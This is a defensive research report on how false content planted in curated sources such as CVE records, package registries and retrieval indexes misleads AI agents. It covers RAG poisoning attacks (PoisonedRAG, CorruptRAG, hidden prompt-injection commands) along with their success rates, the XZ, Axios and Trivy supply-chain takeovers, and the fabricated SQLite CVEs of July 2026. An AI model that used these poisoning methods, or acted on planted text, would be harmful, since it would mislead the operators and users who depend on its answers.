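# Upstream Poisoning of Curated Knowledge Bases Used by AI Agents

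## How agents come to rely on curated sources, and who can write to them

A curated knowledge base is a collection of records or documents maintained by a named body that decides what to admit. Examples include the international list of known software vulnerabilities, a government's official edition of its laws, a company's map of its own code, and a registry from which programming tools fetch documentation. AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They look facts up in such collections and often treat what they find as true. Upstream poisoning means deliberately placing false content in a source before it reaches the agent's operator, so that it arrives as trusted material.

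Operators have good reason to let agents look things up, because a model's training data stop at some date and a model that lacks a fact may still give a confident wrong answer. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* of December 2025 makes this argument for connecting AI systems to official US publications, which the systems can consult instead of guessing.

### Looking things up

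The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The operator splits the documents into short passages, perhaps a hundred words each. A program called an encoder turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the operator stores these lists in an index. When a question comes in, an encoder converts it the same way. A search program called the retriever then scores each passage by how close its numbers are to the question's and picks the best few, often five or ten. The model receives the question and those passages and writes its answer from them.

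A retrieval-grounded agent searches for text in a loop. It can search again in different words, open a whole document, and then act on what it has read, for instance by editing a file.

In a structured database query, by contrast, a program looks up an entry by its key, such as the vulnerability number CVE-2026-11822, and gets that entry or nothing. Official publishers have begun to offer agents direct interfaces. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) runs GovInfo, a repository of federal publications, and GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* announces a server that gives every model the same response to the same request.

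To poison a similarity search, an attacker has to write a false passage that outranks everything else in the collection for a question whose wording they can only guess. But a lookup by key involves no ranking, so an attacker who controls the entry can decide what the lookup returns.

### What a few false texts can do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) described what has become the baseline attack. The attacker chooses a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook. The retriever must then select the planted text, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues wrote a separate piece of the text for each requirement. They used GPT-4 to write the piece that misleads the model, a passage of about 30 words reporting the false answer as news. In the version where the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the other piece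 was just the question itself, because retrievers select text that closely resembles the question. Each text took about two calls to GPT-4.

They planted five such texts per question in three collections of passages. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions with the collection of 2.7 million passages, 99% with the collection of 5.2 million and 91% with the collection of 8.8 million.

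Those models are now outdated, and the test favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model usually read little besides planted text. Korn (2026) argues in *Architecture Matters* that this measures whether a model goes along with a context full of planted text, not how it weighs conflicting evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, a harder version for the attacker because it uses only one false text per question. That text also claims that many sources giving the correct answer are out of date.

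Korn tested CorruptRAG, an attack that plants a single false text, on 921 questions with GPT-5-mini as the model. Among questions that each system answered correctly when not attacked, the attack succeeded on 82% against plain RAG, 44% against an agent that could search repeatedly, and 24% against a system that wrote code to compare about 2,600 passages at a time. Korn could not tell how much of the last system's improvement came from better reasoning and how much from the large number of clean passages around the false one.

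The number of clean passages affects how often attacks succeed. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. They also made medium and large versions of each collection by adding passages that gave the correct answers. The figures below are success rates in percent for three of the attacks on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. The defences ran on the original collection.

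| Attack | Original collection | Medium enlargement | Large enlargement | With perplexity filter | With InstructRAG | With TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62 | 11 | 3 | 60 | 57 | 5 |
| CorruptRAG (fluent version) | 88 | 50 | 20 | 89 | 62 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 94 | 16 | 8 | 94 | 41 | 3 |

PoisonedRAG did worse here than in the original experiments, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the different model. The steep fall from left to right occurs because, for most questions, the five retrieved passages included only one correct passage with the original collection but several with the enlarged ones.

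This protection is weaker in curated sources because it depended on duplicates, and removing duplicates is a large part of a curator's job. A curator normally keeps one entry per fact, such as one record per vulnerability or one official text per statute.

A perplexity filter, which discards text to which a language model assigns low probability, gave almost no protection because the planted passages read like ordinary prose. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the system answers, held the success rate of these attacks to 5% or less, but the system then answered only about 70% of the target questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no current defence gives robust protection.

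Other researchers have studied the search stage, and their results depend on the attack. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that a simple defense, mixing keyword search with similarity search, blocked every attack of one type. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested a different attack against the same mixture, plus a second program to re-rank the results, and found that the attack still succeeded 41.5% of the time. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) found that experiments that skip the search stage overstate how well attacks work. The search stage can protect an agent only when it ranks records, so an agent that fetches a record by its number gets no such protection.

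### False facts and hidden instructions

In prompt injection, the last attack in the table, the attacker hides a command in the text, such as an order to give a certain answer whenever a certain question comes up, and hopes the model obeys it. The other two attacks, PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, instead plant a false statement and leave the model to draw the natural conclusion.

InstructRAG, a defence that changes how the system handles what it retrieves, cut prompt injection from 94% to 41% but PoisonedRAG, which plants false facts, only from 62% to 57%. A filter or a human reviewer can look for commands, which are out of place in a reference work, but a wrong version number in a vulnerability record looks exactly like a right one. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) also distinguishes some attacks on agents, which require contact with the running agent or control over what one of its tools returns,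 from the poisoning of public knowledge, which an attacker can do in advance without any contact with the victim. For curated sources, false facts are the harder problem, and planting them is the form of upstream poisoning that matters.

### Open pages and governed sources

All the laboratory attacks assume that the attacker can add text to the collection. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that this access is easy to get in practice on the open web. Deep-research agents run many searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions, 17–23% of what three open-source agents retrieved came from pages on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where the public supplies the content. The agents often retrieved the same few pages for differently worded questions.

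The three researchers then simulated an attack by altering search results on their way to the agents, without changing the live web. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search snippet of one page per topic. Between 22% and 37% of all reports named the invented product or business, rising to 38–51% when the search engine had returned the altered page. Filters did not help, because the planted text was more fluent than genuine posts, and a filter for odd writing would have removed the genuine ones.

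The attack failed on one topic, weight-loss supplements. Hardly any public page recurred in those searches, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominated the results, and the planted text never reached an agent. The attack did work on questions about supplements more generally. When given 460 questions adapted from enthusiasts' forums, one agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

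Results like these are a reason to use governed sources, where a known publisher limits who can write and reviews what goes in. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov remark that the write access most poisoning research assumes is often unrealistic for curated stores. The publisher can also affect users' trust. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an assistant that draws its answers from World Bank reports, and participants said they trusted the material partly because of the standing of the institutions behind it.

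Some designers have turned the same preference into an operating rule. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, says agents may use untrusted material to form hypotheses, but not to change anything without independent checks. When considering a change, the agent should favour recent and authoritative sources. The rule is sensible, but it also makes a false entry in an authoritative source more useful to an attacker, because the agent can act on it directly when it would not act on a forum post.

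Governed sources may therefore remove the attack, or they may shift it to the people who maintain those sources. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) argues that a check on what publishers may claim to agents moves trust without removing it, and is worthwhile only if the trust ends up somewhere smaller and easier to audit. Applying that standard to a knowledge base means counting the write paths, the routes by which content can enter or change, and asking who watches each one.

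### One record, from reporter to agent

A CVE record, an entry in the shared international list of publicly known software vulnerabilities, passes through many hands before an agent reads it.

Anyone can start the process by reporting a flaw. Software makers often handle reports about their own products. If a product's maker does not take part in the programme, MITRE, which serves as the programme's secretariat, accepts requests from the public through a web form. The submitter has to identify the affected product, categorise the flaw and say they believe in good faith that it is real and new.

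The curators of CVE records are CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations permitted to assign CVE numbers and publish the records. They include software companies, research groups, national response teams and firms that run bug bounties. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, call for "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists. If a CNA still cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number anyway, so that people can identify and discuss the issue. A CNA that did not make the product should try to tell the company or project that did. CNAs of last resort, which take cases no other CNA covers, may skip that step for suppliers outside the programme when resources are short. MITRE, one of these, promises to assess the evidence "to the extent practical".

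These rules are reasonable for a catalogue meant to give a possible problem a common name. They suit a reader who will investigate further, but are much less suitable for an agent that takes each record as established fact. In July 2026, *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026), written by the database's creator, warned of dozens of apparently fictitious records that had got into the catalogue.

A CNA can correct, merge or reject its records after publication, and in urgent cases the secretariat can edit a record at the request of one of the programme's top-level bodies. The programme needs these powers to fix mistakes, but they also allow in-place modification, in which someone with the right permissions alters an entry that readers already trust.

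In the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the enricher is NIST, the US standards agency, which republishes CVE records and adds severity scores, lists of affected products and weakness types to some of them. NIST staff can write to the NVD, and an agent may rely on what they add when deciding what to fix first. But staff may not be able to examine the underlying claim. The Next Web reports that the backlog passed 27,000 records by the end of 2025, and according to SC Media the automated intake doesn't require anyone to reproduce the flaw independently.

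Aggregators then copy the record, and each one's staff and import programs can write to its copy. Vulners' page *CVE-2026-11822* (2026) lists 18 related entries for a single SQLite record first published on 9 June 2026. Debian, Alpine Linux and the Chinese and European vulnerability databases had it the same day, and Microsoft followed on 11 June. An agent that searches for confirmation will find plenty of entries, but many may derive from one CNA's text. Repeated searching helped Korn's agent because the other passages were clean, whereas copies of a false record would push it toward the false answer.

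Some aggregators do check the records. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, analysed one of the disputed SQLite records and found that the reported flaw did not affect its products. But Red Hat's page for *CVE-2026-51296* still opens by describing the flaw as real, with the correction underneath.

Next, the agent's operator takes a snapshot, a copy of the data at one point in time. The operator's staff and scheduled imports can write to the snapshot. A checksum can confirm that the copy matches the source. RAGShield, a proposal to admit only signed documents, would also check who issued each one. Neither can establish that the content is true. If the curator later rejects a record, the snapshot keeps it until the next update.

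The operator builds the index from the snapshot. Anyone with access to the indexing system can add passages, and Zou and colleagues list company insiders among the possible attackers. Even without an attacker, splitting a page like Red Hat's into passages could separate the alarming description from the correction below it, and a search might return only the description.

The agent at the end of the chain may be the first party to compare the record with real code. In a design from NVIDIA, specialised agents research a vulnerability, inspect the software package and judge whether an attacker could exploit it. Such an agent might notice that a record describes a function that does not exist. The Next Web warns that a coding agent could instead search for the nonexistent function and then change working code to fix the reported flaw. The outcome depends on whether the operator has told the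 agent to test the record or to act on it.

### Four origins of a false entry

Suppose the record that reaches the agent names the wrong version of a program as safe. An analyst at the CNA may have mistyped the version number (honest error). A stranger who was malicious, careless or too trusting of a chatbot may have sent the claim in through a public form, and nobody tested it (an unvetted submission). An employee with permission to publish may have changed the number on purpose (an insider change), or an outsider may have stolen that employee's login and changed it (a compromised account). In each case, the agent receives the same field under the same CVE number from the same publisher.

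Upstream poisoning includes changes that insiders make to mislead and deliberate falsification through a stolen account, but not honest error. An unvetted submission can be either poisoning or honest error, depending on the submitter's intention, which readers can't tell from the text.

Korn's experiments suggest that a false document can mislead an agent whether or not anyone meant it to. Alongside CorruptRAG, Korn tested a plainly written false passage as a stand-in for the outdated or mistaken documents that every organisation has. When the search retrieved that passage, it misled plain RAG on 49% of questions and the searching agent on 15%. Craft clearly helps an attacker, since the corresponding figures for CorruptRAG were 82% and 44%. But the plain passage still did real harm, even when competing with passages that gave the right answer. An agent reading a single official record has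 no such passages to compare it with.

The curator holds most of the evidence that could distinguish the four cases, including who submitted the claim, which account changed the entry and when, and what the entry said before. The remedies also differ. Testing reported flaws before publication would catch many errors and invented submissions. The CVE Program requires CNAs to disable or otherwise manage inactive user accounts promptly, which leaves fewer logins to steal. Neither measure does much to stop a trusted editor from deliberately publishing something false, or a thief from using that editor's active account.

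## Software supply chain attacks that went through maintainers

In a software supply chain attack, someone alters a program before it reaches its users, who then install it as an ordinary update. Victims of several such attacks have published detailed accounts, so outsiders know far more about how attackers take over a trusted software project than about how they might take over a knowledge base.

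Many of the affected programs are open source. Anyone can read the code and propose a change, called a patch, but only the maintainers can accept it and publish a new release. A maintainer therefore does much the same job as the curator of a knowledge base.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008 and continued to maintain the tools as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs from public emails and code changes how someone using the name Jia Tan took over the project.

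Tan sent a first patch, a small file of editor settings, on 29 October 2021. The patches that followed look harmless even in hindsight. In April 2022 someone named Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Tan's work was waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's patches. In May someone named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for the delays and said that Tan might take on a bigger role.

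The emails became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that the maintainer had lost interest. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and Ens answered that he should hand part of the project to someone else. By the end of the month Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the complainers' email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. The complainers were probably invented to push Collin into sharing control.

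Tan could change the code directly by 30 December 2022, 14 months after submitting a first patch, and published a first release in March 2023. Two days later Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs. In June the project accepted a performance patch from a "Hans Jansen", who also seems not to exist. The backdoor later attached itself to code from this patch. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to a host that Tan controlled, which, like each earlier step, had an innocent explanation.

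The backdoor came in two parts. On 23 February 2024, Tan added test files containing most of it to the project's public source code repository. Compression programs need odd and damaged files for testing, and the project's notes already explained that people had made many of its test files by hand, so reviewers had no readable source to check.

The other part was a script that Tan put only in the release archive, so people reading the repository could see the test files but not the script that activated them. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora often build a program from an archive that its maintainer prepares, and these archives normally contain a few build scripts that are not in the repository. Tan changed one of these scripts so that, while a distribution was building XZ, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and inserted it into liblzma, the project's compression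 library.

The target was SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote server. SSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but several distributions modify it in a way that loads the library indirectly. On those systems the attacker could hide any command in the start of a connection, and the server would run it without requiring a login.

Andres Freund, a database developer, found the backdoor while investigating slow SSH logins on test installations of Debian. The logins were using a lot of processor time, and a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. Red Hat's testers had met similar errors in early March, and Tan had responded with a misleading fix and then a revised backdoor. Freund first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to the XZ project. He warned the distributions privately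 on 28 March, 33 days after the first backdoored release, and published his findings the next day in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

Few systems were affected, because the bad versions had mostly reached only pre-release distributions, such as the Fedora 40 beta. The attacker came close to reaching many more. On the day of Freund's private warning, Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt the newest version. According to the encyclopedia article *XZ Utils backdoor*, Ubuntu's publisher delayed a beta release by a week and rebuilt every package as a precaution.

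Signatures gave no protection. Collin confirms that Tan created and signed both bad archives, and the signatures were valid because Tan really was a maintainer. Reviewing the repository couldn't have revealed the script either. Comparing the archive with the repository would have caught it, but apparently nobody did this. Arch Linux switched to building XZ from the repository on the day of Freund's warning.

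### SolarWinds

Attackers compromised SolarWinds through its build system, without needing to become maintainers. The company sells Orion, a program that businesses and government agencies use to monitor their networks. In 2019 intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the machines that turn Orion's source code into the finished product. Their malware waited for an Orion build to start, swapped in an altered source file, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the altered build with its genuine certificate.

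Customers began receiving the altered updates in March 2020. The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor in December while investigating a break-in at its own offices. SolarWinds told investors that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. The attackers followed up on only a small share of them, which US officials put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

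In the SolarWinds attack, the reviewed source code was clean, and the signature proved only that SolarWinds had issued the program. Nobody outside the build system checked that the finished program matched the source. Reproducible builds address this gap by letting outsiders repeat a build and compare the results.

Attackers still use this route. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (November 2026) reported that attackers had abused a project's release automation to distribute malicious versions of its software.

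### Axios

Axios is a library that JavaScript programs use to send web requests. Developers download it from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. In March 2026 an attacker took over the account of Axios's lead maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's description of how it happened.

The attacker posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, with what seemed to be fake profiles of the company's team. During a later video meeting, apparently with several people on the call, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine, including access to the npm account.

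At 00:21 UTC on 31 March the attacker published a new version of Axios. The source code was unchanged, but the new version had an extra dependency, a second package that npm would install automatically along with Axios and that downloaded malware. Outsiders noticed within about 40 minutes and posted warnings on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete them. Another maintainer had fewer permissions and couldn't lock the account, so he contacted npm, which removed the bad versions at 03:15.

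Axios has over 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. Those figures indicate how many people the attack could have reached in three hours, but the number of infected machines is unknown. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, found that faults in the malware limited the damage on Windows and Linux. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, attribute the attack to a financially motivated group linked to North Korea.

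Tafani-Dereeper also noted that npm's public data showed an automated GitHub process had published the previous version of Axios. The malicious version had no such record because the attacker had published it directly from the maintainer's account, whose email address had also changed. Anyone could have seen the difference, but npm accepted releases published either way. The maintainer had turned on two-factor authentication, but it didn't help once the attacker controlled the maintainer's computer.

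Account theft can happen on a much larger scale. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports that an attacker used thousands of stolen accounts to run credential-stealing code in at least 1,806 repositories.

### Trivy

Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security, scans other software for known vulnerabilities. Its takeover began with a mistake in the project's GitHub automation. According to the security company Snyk, one setting makes GitHub run an automatic job with access to the project's passwords and keys whenever an outsider proposes a change. If the job also runs the outsider's code, that code can steal the passwords and keys.

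Attackers extracted a privileged access token this way in late February 2026. Aqua noticed, disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the credentials they still had to publish a malicious version of the Trivy scanner through the project's own release automation.

The attackers also changed old releases. Many users run Trivy through a GitHub component and refer to it by a version label, which can be moved to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the component's 77 labels to malicious copies. They copied the original authors' names, dates and descriptions to make the project's history look normal. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the forgeries lacked the original signatures, and some changes dated 2021 were built on code from March 2026. GitHub still displayed "Immutable"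 beside the altered releases.

The malicious component stole passwords and keys and then ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected. Aqua contained the attack after about three hours, but the altered component remained a danger for about 12 hours. On 22 March the attackers got back in and published more malicious versions. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the security firm Mandiant counted more than 1,000 affected cloud software environments across the campaign, which investigators attribute to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

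The European Commission, which publishes official texts, received the bad version of Trivy as a normal update. The same day, the attackers obtained a key to cloud accounts behind its europa.eu websites. The Commission's security staff got the first alerts five days later. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, says the attackers stole about 92 gigabytes of compressed data but did not tamper with any website. They had reached an official publisher's infrastructure, but happened to want data to sell or leak.

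### The same routes into a knowledge base

| Case | From malicious release to discovery | Check that failed | Equivalent in a knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | 33 days | Nobody compared the release archive with the public source | Curator takeover |
| SolarWinds | About nine months | Nobody compared the finished program with the source | Altered import pipeline |
| Axios | About 40 minutes | npm accepted a release that skipped the usual process | Stolen editing credentials |
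| Trivy | About three hours | Aqua replaced only some of the exposed credentials | Stolen credentials of an automated editor |

A curator takeover could closely follow the pattern of the XZ attack. A small team with a long backlog has good reason to promote a volunteer who has sent useful corrections for a year. The new curator could then approve false entries under their own name, and every signature and access check would pass.

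The import pipeline is the set of programs that receives, converts and publishes records. If an attacker changed one of these programs to alter a version number during publication, curators would still see the right number in their editing system, but agents would receive the wrong one with the publisher's valid signature. Reviewing submissions more carefully wouldn't help, because the number is changed after review.

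An attacker with stolen editing credentials can modify trusted entries in place, as the Trivy attackers did. A CVE number stays the same when someone edits its record, just as a Trivy version label stayed the same when the code it pointed to changed. Aqua now tells users to refer to the code by a fingerprint computed from it instead, because the fingerprint changes if the code does.

An attacker who can run commands on a knowledge base's servers might also be able to change its records without an editor's account. *Hackers Exploited CVSS 10.0 Hex.pm RCE Flaw* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that attackers had used a decade-old flaw to run commands on six servers of Hex.pm, a package registry.

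### Where the comparison fails

Malicious code has to do something, and people can observe what it does. The XZ backdoor caused memory errors and slowed logins by half a second, which Freund noticed. The Axios malware contacted a server. A false sentence in a database has no such side effects, so somebody has to compare it with the facts. Researchers can do this for some records, for example by testing whether a given version of a program has a flaw, but each record takes skilled work.

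A false entry is also much easier to make and to excuse than a backdoor like Tan's. Tan needed hidden files, an altered script and more than two years, while a corrupt curator might need to change only one digit, which would look like a typing error if anyone noticed. Freund considered whether someone had broken into Tan's computer, but thought this less likely than Tan's involvement because Tan had spent weeks writing to mailing lists about supposed fixes, and a single wrong digit would not leave that kind of evidence.

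For the same reason, one of the simplest software defences may work less well for records. Tafani-Dereeper recommends a waiting period, during which a system ignores newly published versions so that others have time to find problems. A one-day wait would have avoided the bad Axios releases, but it would not have stopped the XZ or SolarWinds attacks. With records, waiting protects the reader only if somebody is checking the facts in the meantime. It also delays warnings about vulnerabilities that criminals are already using.

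A false record in a knowledge base is easier to clean up than a malicious program in a software registry. Once the curator corrects the record, every agent that looks it up gets the correct version. Removing a program from a registry doesn't remove it from computers that have already installed it, and the attacker keeps any passwords the program stole. The security firm Binarly reported in August 2025 that several Debian images on Docker Hub, a site for ready-made software packages, still contained the XZ backdoor.

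But this advantage depends on agents reading the live source rather than an old snapshot, and a correction doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If the agent marked a dangerous program as safe in April, the program may stay unpatched even after the curator fixes the record in May.

### An illustration with 12 sources

Suppose an agent relies on 12 sources, and each has a 1% chance per year of being compromised. The 1% is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy, since nobody has measured the real rate. Suppose also that the chances are independent, so that a compromise at one source makes a compromise at another neither more nor less likely. Each source then has a 99% chance of staying clean, and the chance that at least one of the 12 does not is:

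1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 1 − 0.886 ≈ 0.114

That is about 11% a year. An agent that acts on whatever any single source tells it faces this whole risk.

An agent that confirms each fact with a second source seems much safer. If each source has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, and the two are independent, the chance that attackers compromise both that year is one in 10,000.

If all 12 sources copy one upstream database and have no other weakness, the chance of any compromise drops from 11% to 1%. However, a compromise then affects all 12, so a second source contains the same false fact. The chance of this is 1%, a hundred times higher than without the shared upstream.

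Real sources probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If each of the 12 sources keeps its own 1% risk and all of them share a tool with a 1% risk of a compromise that would affect every source, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.99^13, or about 12%, compared with 11% without the shared tool. But the chance that all 12 fail together rises from almost nothing to about 1%. An operator who looks only at the chance of at least one compromise would miss this increase.

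The Commission's breach shows that publishers that look separate can share a weak point. The stolen data related to websites of up to 71 clients of one hosting service, including at least 29 EU bodies other than the Commission. Publishers also share a weak point when they copy data from the same source, as when many vulnerability databases repeat one CVE record.

Attackers can also use one compromise to cause the next. TeamPCP put malware in a tool that programmers use, stole the credentials of programmers who were writing other tools, and then published malicious versions of those tools, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg, quoted in Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026). In March 2026 the group compromised LiteLLM, a program that connects users to more than 100 language models, and collected keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations.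 Investigators estimate that the whole campaign exposed more than 500,000 credentials (Otto, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, 2026).

Tafani-Dereeper judged with reasonable confidence that the Axios and TeamPCP attacks were unrelated, although they happened in the same month. But once attackers have compromised one source, a fixed 1% risk estimate is too low for any other source whose staff use the same tools. The added risk lasts as long as the stolen credentials work. At Trivy, attackers were still using their access three weeks after Aqua thought it had shut them out.

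## The fabricated SQLite vulnerability records of July 2026

In July 2026 someone got dozens of false records into the CVE list with little more than a new GitHub account and, apparently, MITRE's public request form. Unlike the XZ and Trivy attackers, they did not have to take over a trusted role or account. Many of the records concerned SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside phones, web browsers and many other programs.

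### From publication to withdrawal

The account, programmervuln, posted 55 advisories, short write-ups of supposed security flaws. Besides SQLite, they covered LibRaw, which reads camera images, and ESP32-audioI2S, which plays audio on small devices. MITRE published CVE records that linked to the advisories. *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026), from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, shows that MITRE reserved one of the CVE numbers on 7 June, seven weeks before it published the first records on 27 July.

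CVE-2026-51302 was one of the fabricated records. According to its description, a remote attacker could crash SQLite 3.41, read sensitive data or possibly run code on the machine. The version number appeared only in that description. The original record, preserved in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), had "n/a" in the separate fields for vendor, product and version.

Other organisations copied the record within an hour. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows that the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre logged it at 15:41 UTC and picked up the NVD's copy at 16:34. At 16:01, an import account at Red Hat opened an internal file on the flaw, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026).

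The next morning, 28 July, Nair (2026), in *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite*, asked the SQLite packagers for Fedora, which Red Hat sponsors, to check a related record. Petr Khartskhaev replied in under five hours that this record and CVE-2026-51298 were "completely bogus", but his reply stayed in the bug tracker for one package. About an hour later, CVE-2026-51302 received its first severity score, and shortly after midnight Red Hat's own data listed it with a severity of 10 out of 10.

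On the morning of 29 July the Dutch centre issued a public advisory, NCSC-NL's *Kwetsbaarheid verholpen in SQLite door SQLite Consortium* ("Vulnerability fixed in SQLite by SQLite Consortium", 2026). The centre said that SQLite's makers had released updates to fix the flaw. The CVE description had not mentioned a fix, so the centre, a government body, had added this false claim itself.

SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, posted his warning at 14:24 UTC that day, after security analysts had emailed him about the records. Hipp wrote that none of the records in a random sample were valid. The Linux company SUSE had told him that it ran many of the records through Anthropic's model Claude, which classified them as fabricated.

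MITRE was still adding records when the security company JFrog published an audit, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), on 30 July. The cloud security company Wiz lists another false SQLite entry as published the same day, in *CVE-2026-51294*.

MITRE withdrew CVE-2026-51302 at 14:34 UTC on 31 July, just under four days after publishing it, and replaced the description with an instruction not to use the record. Later that day, the Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith reported in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026) that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch.

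The Dutch centre crossed out its advisory on 3 August and added that an AI model had very probably hallucinated the flaw. However, the machine-readable version, NCSC-NL (2026), still listed SQLite as "known_affected" with a score of 10.0, so a program that reads only those two fields would still get the false warning. Wiz also relays a report that Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, withdrew an advisory.

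### Who assigned the scores

Security teams often decide what to fix first by CVSS score, a standard severity rating from 0 to 10. Published accounts disagree about who gave CVE-2026-51302 its high scores. Berger writes that the NVD flagged the SQLite records as critical and that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, agreed. The Next Web's report *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* also attributes the critical rating to the NVD.

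The 9.8 score for CVE-2026-51302 appears to have come from CISA. MITRE published the entry without a score. NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026), last changed on 28 July, has the note "NVD assessment not yet provided" where NIST's score would go. It lists CISA, which has permission to add data to other organisations' CVE records, as the source of the weakness type. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows that the score was added in the same update as that weakness type. The score is easy to mistake for NIST's because the NVD displays other organisations' scores alongside its own.

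Red Hat assigned the 10.0. Unlike CISA, it judged that an attack could affect more than the vulnerable program itself. The two ratings differed only in this component, called scope. Berger saw the 10.0 on 29 July and found that Red Hat had lowered it to 7.6 by the next day.

OpenCVE, which combines data from several sources, removed CISA's severity score of 9.8 after the rejection but kept Red Hat's original score of 10.0. In November it still displayed "10.0 Critical" above MITRE's instruction not to use the record.

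### How JFrog tested CVE-2026-51302

JFrog's researchers downloaded SQLite's official source code, checked out the versions the advisories named, and compared each claim with the code. They then built those versions in isolated containers and ran each advisory's test commands, word for word, under AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors. They also compared each advisory with the product and version data in the public databases.

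The advisory for CVE-2026-51302 alleged a use-after-free, an error in which a program frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it. An attacker who controls what the memory holds by then may be able to take over the program. The advisory claimed that the function sqlite3ReleaseTempReg freed memory that another function, exprComputeOperands, then used.

The second function does not exist in version 3.41. SQLite's developers added it in the middle of 2025, more than two years later.

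The alleged mechanism is impossible too. To run a query, SQLite translates it into a series of steps, which keep their intermediate results in numbered slots called registers. When a step no longer needs a temporary register, sqlite3ReleaseTempReg adds the register's number to a list so that a later step can reuse the register. It doesn't free any memory, so there is no freed memory for another function to misuse. When the researchers ran the advisory's test query, it finished normally.

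### The other five audited records

All five of the other records that Berger describes in detail also alleged a use-after-free.

| Record | Score | Alleged flaw | What the code shows | Result of the supplied test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | Deleting a list leaves other structures pointing to it; fixed in version 3.51.3 | No such pointers exist, and 3.51.3 did not change the file | SQLite rejected it as invalid SQL |
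| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | Deleting an expression leaves a pointer to part of it | The cited lines are a comment and a request for memory | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | A function that edits JSON data uses freed memory | The function does not exist in 3.41.0 | Stopped at a JSON error |
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | Line 3555 frees memory that line 3575 uses | The file has only 2,706 lines in 3.41.0 | Stopped at a JSON error |
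| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | SQLite reads a sorting list after deleting it | SQLite clears the pointer immediately after the deletion | Returned correctly sorted results |

The failed tests are weaker evidence than the source code. In the tests for CVE-2026-51303, CVE-2026-51297 and CVE-2026-51296, SQLite stopped before it reached the part that supposedly contained the flaw, so they could not have revealed it even if it existed. JFrog's case against these three records depends on reading the source code.

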